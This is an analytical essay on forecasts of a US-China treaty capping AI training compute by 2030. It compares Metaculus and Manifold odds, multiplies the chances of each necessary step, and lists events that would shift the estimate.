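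Forecasters have given weaker treaties better odds. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16% chance that the US and China would both be "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" by 2030, and a 26% chance that both would have signed one. Both odds had fallen. The chance of both being party to a treaty was 20% in October 2024 and 19% in July 2025 (Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*), and the chance of both signing one was 35% in January 2025 (Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*).

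Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, in which the price of a bet serves as the probability. In March 2026, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* showed a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033, and *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 6% chance of an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027. In May, *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* showed a 34% chance of a US-China treaty by 2030 that involves security features in AI chips.

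AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack, the host of a Lawfare podcast said in August. He also cut the chance of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. Plan A, the deal he recommends, gained only three of those ten points, so the rest must have gone to other outcomes, which in his scheme include a short American slowdown, sabotage of Chinese projects and a complete shutdown.

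The nearest thing to an expert panel is a 2023 workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience". One group also wrote a scenario in which terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the United States then leads negotiations on a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. China resists at first but joins because its access to chips depends on joining. The treaty would be a verified ceiling, since the scenario includes chip tracking and remote shutdown. But in the scenario China is at least five years behind. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the gap was about six months, so the offer of chips would now give Washington much less leverage.

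| Event | Odds | Forecasters and date | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, possibly non-binding, involving chip security features by 2030 | 34% | 3 traders on Manifold, May 2026 | 1 or 2 |
| Both have signed a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 26% | 26 on Metaculus, October 2025 | 2 |
| Both are party to such a treaty by 2030 | 16% | 22 on Metaculus, October 2025 | 2 |
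| Agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | 144 on Metaculus, June 2026 | 3 |
| AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030 | 5% | 110 on Metaculus, June 2026 | 3 |
| Agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 | 6% | 10 traders on Manifold, March 2026 | 3 |
| Enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 | 23% | 9 traders on Manifold, March 2026 | 3 to 5, or none if China stays out |
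| Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | 4, if it includes a FLOP limit |

### How much depends on the wording

The two questions about treaties that control or monitor AI show the effect of wording most clearly, because they appeared on the same page at the same time. Forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be "party to" such a treaty, but 26% when the wording was "signed by". Extending the deadline by five years, to 2035, had less effect, raising the "party to" forecast by nine points to 25%, or about two points a year.

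In the June 2026 questions, too, an agreement to limit frontier development has almost twice the odds of an AGI-limiting treaty, even though it has a year less to happen. A president can make an agreement without a treaty, and limiting development could require much less than limiting AGI. The two questions also drew different groups of forecasters, which may explain part of the gap.

Manifold's chip question has the highest odds and the easiest conditions. A non-binding treaty in which the two countries agreed to develop the security features would be enough for a yes. The moratorium question is stricter but is a poor proxy for a verified ceiling. It could resolve yes without China if an American-led coalition adopted a moratorium and threatened those who refused it. A working US-China ceiling could still leave it at no, because a moratorium without such threats counts only if the European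 Union and the United Kingdom take part.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of each necessary step. For the route through a crisis, multiply the chance of a sufficient crisis in time, the chance that both governments then choose a compute ceiling, the chance that they agree on a text in time, and the chance that inspections are working by the end of 2030:

0.4 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%

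All inputs here and in the table below are illustrative. The hopeful and doubtful columns show how much the answer changes when every input shifts in the same direction.

| | Doubtful | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient crisis in time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both governments choose a ceiling | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Agreement in time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Working inspections in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
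| **Chance through a crisis** | **0.06%** | **1.2%** | **12%** |
| Both choose a ceiling without a crisis | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Added by the route without a crisis | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **0.07%** | **1.4%** | **13%** |

A crisis is sufficient if it alarms both governments, both attribute it to AI, and it happens by about mid-2028, or by August 2029 if a text is ready. The incidents of 2026 suggest that accidents will be common, but none met this standard, so the probability of 0.4 is a guess between two plausible views.

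The figure for choosing a ceiling is low because there are many alternatives. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance to the US government taking control of an American AI company or project before 2029, more than twice the chance of a US-China agreement by the same date. One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that a government takeover would be the simplest response to public anger at AI companies, and that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. A more hopeful 2023 forecast gave a 40% chance of serious negotiations on limiting training runs, but only if policymakers and the public in both countries were already alarmed and campaigners were pushing hard, so 0.4 appears in the hopeful column.

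Even governments that wanted a ceiling might fail to agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. According to Astral Codex Ten, China could accept Plan A because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. That is also a good reason for Washington to refuse. Friedman's objection is weaker against a plain ceiling, which would not require American companies to share their methods.

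The bargaining also depends on the size of the US lead. In June, 49 Metaculus forecasters expected a lead of about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures. With a lead that small, the United States would give up less by stopping, but in Gan's model near-equal rivals find it harder to deter each other from cheating.

The estimate for inspections assumes a ceiling near the frontier and heavy reliance on human inspectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A will probably take one to two years to be ready. If that work began only after signing, it could use up all the remaining time.

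Without a crisis, a ceiling would probably start with domestic rules. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A should have put serious American regulation before the deal with China, because a government that already limits its own companies can invite a rival to match those limits. He also thought domestic rules were easier to pass, since many Americans want them whatever China does. About 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow development and coordinate this with other countries. But an American limit would still need a Chinese counterpart and inspectors in both countries by 2030, so this route adds little to the probability of a verified ceiling by then.

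### Why a plain product is too low

The multiplication is exact only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. People often estimate each step separately, averaging over every kind of crisis. This usually makes the product too low, because whatever makes one step succeed tends to help the next.

Suppose that a quarter of sufficient crises are severe and that severe crises improve the chances of every later step:

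| | Severe crisis | Milder crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments choose a ceiling | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Agreement in time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Working inspections in time | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All three | 25% | 0.6% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the averages, which are the middle estimate's inputs, gives a 3% chance of all three steps. The real chance is 6.8%, because most governments that choose a ceiling do so after a severe crisis. Once they have chosen one, the chance of agreement in time is 0.6 rather than 0.4, and once they have agreed, the chance of working inspections is 0.75 rather than 0.5. Multiplying 6.8% by the 0.4 chance of a crisis gives 2.7%, whereas using 3% would give 1.2%. The route without a crisis brings the total to about 3%.

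The link can also work the other way, because a severe crisis that puts both armed forces on alert could make governments want a limit but refuse inspectors. The correction is therefore smaller if the most likely severe crises are military.

Uncertainty about the inputs has a similar effect. Giving 15% weight to the hopeful column, 50% to the middle one and 35% to the doubtful one produces a probability of 2.7%, more than 70% of which comes from the hopeful column. Much of the disagreement about a verified ceiling is therefore about how much weight to give the hopeful column.

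The Metaculus forecasts lead to a similar figure. They put the chance of a signed limit by the end of 2028 or 2029 at 5–9%. If a third of such limits were set in FLOP and had inspectors at work by the end of 2030, the chance of a verified ceiling would be about 2–3%. The extra year and the incidents since June would raise this a little.

### Odds for each level

The ranges below are judgements based on these forecasts and calculations, not statistical intervals. Each row includes all the higher levels.

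| Outcome by 31 December 2030 | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above: a shared reporting threshold | 12% | 5–20% |
| Level 3 or above: a signed ceiling | 6% | 3–12% |
| Level 4 or above: a verified ceiling | 3% | 1–6% |
| Level 5: a near-global ceiling far below the 2026 frontier | 0.2% | 0.05–1% |

Level 2 is much more likely than a ceiling because it forbids nothing and could build on thresholds already in law. Its estimated odds are still lower than the 16–26% on Metaculus because a treaty could monitor AI without setting a common FLOP threshold. Level 1 needs no estimate because the two governments have already agreed to hold a dialogue.

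About half of signed ceilings would reach Level 4 in time. Past inspections began slowly, but the share is this high because the two governments are unlikely to sign a ceiling unless they have first worked out how to check it. A ceiling signed in the second half of 2030 would almost certainly stay at Level 3 until after the deadline.

Level 5 is extremely unlikely because almost every state with substantial computing capacity would have to join within four years, probably after mass harm. Scher and colleagues point out that people could support a halt for reasons other than fear of losing control of AI, such as mass unemployment and international instability. This widens the possible coalition but does little to make it form sooner. Ceilings imposed by a threat of war are also very unlikely. They probably add no more than 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to the probability of Level 4, because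 few of them would put inspectors in both countries.

### How well anyone can know such odds

The outcome in 2030 will be weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a verified ceiling a 3% chance and another gives it 12%. If no ceiling exists by the deadline, the first forecaster will have given that result only 1.1 times the probability the second did (0.97 ÷ 0.88). It would take about 24 independent questions with these same forecasts, all resolving "no", to favour the first forecaster by ten to one.

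The Plan A group's forecasting record lends only some support to its 5–20% estimate. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's contributors, came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, and that Kokotajlo's earlier scenarios have also held up well. But skill at predicting how fast AI improves may not carry over to predicting what the US and Chinese governments will sign. The group also wants Plan A to happen, and its estimate has no deadline and does not require a FLOP ceiling.

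The small markets deserve very little weight. Manifold's probability for an agreement restricting AI research fell from 9% to 6% in three days as the number of traders rose from six to ten. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed 25% although nobody had traded, while an automated analysis on the same page estimated 7%. Larger markets attract real money, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that the two biggest, Polymarket and Kalshi, may not have the right questions on the disputes that matter most.

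Forecasts can also underestimate how quickly people react to a shock. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* put the chance of such a pause for safety reasons before 2027 at 25%. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced pauses by the end of August, though neither company might count under a strict reading of the market's rules on company size. One surprise in a market with three traders does not prove a bias, and a company can stop a training run far more easily than two governments can agree to stop one. Still, the surprise is a reason not to treat very low odds as certain.

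### Events that should change the estimate

New evidence should move the estimate according to how much more likely that evidence would be if a ceiling were coming than if one were not. A 3% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.031 to 1. An event five times as likely in the first case as in the second would raise those odds to 0.155 to 1, or a 13% chance. The multipliers in the table are also illustrative.

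| Event | Effect on the odds | New chance of a verified ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators exchange draft texts with a FLOP limit | × 6 | 16% |
| Each government lets the other's experts test equipment in a working data centre | × 5 | 13% |
| Congress limits training compute at home or gives foreign inspectors a right of entry | × 4 | 11% |
| Another summit statement about keeping AI under human control | × 1.2 | 4% |
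| Either side suspends the AI dialogue for six months | × 0.5 | 1.5% |

A severe crisis that both governments blamed on large training runs would have the greatest effect. In the example with two kinds of crisis, it would raise the chance to about 25% if it came in time. If August 2029 passed without a sufficient crisis, the chance would fall to about 0.4% on the middle inputs, and lower still if negotiators had no draft by then. These effects overlap, so multiplying them all together would count some of the same evidence twice. For example, an exchange of draft texts would be much less surprising after a severe crisis, so it should raise the chance by less than a factor of six.

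A successful first round of the new dialogue should barely change the estimate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue in which the two sides would share risk assessments and ways to reduce risks, but not negotiate. Traders already thought this kind of step was likely. In May 2026, Struct's *Will Trump announce a US China AI safety channel* showed trades at 62 to 65 cents on the dollar, and the White House announced an incident channel in September. The dialogue would be much stronger evidence for a ceiling if the delegations began to include people with authority to negotiate limits and experts who could design inspections.

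American domestic policy may give the earliest sign of whether a ceiling is likely. Kokotajlo's group favours rules such as requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Enforcing such a rule would require records of what the chips were doing, and officials would learn whether companies could hide training from them, although the rule would not cap any single training run. If Congress rejected even this after another serious incident, the chance of a ceiling shared with China would look lower than 3%.
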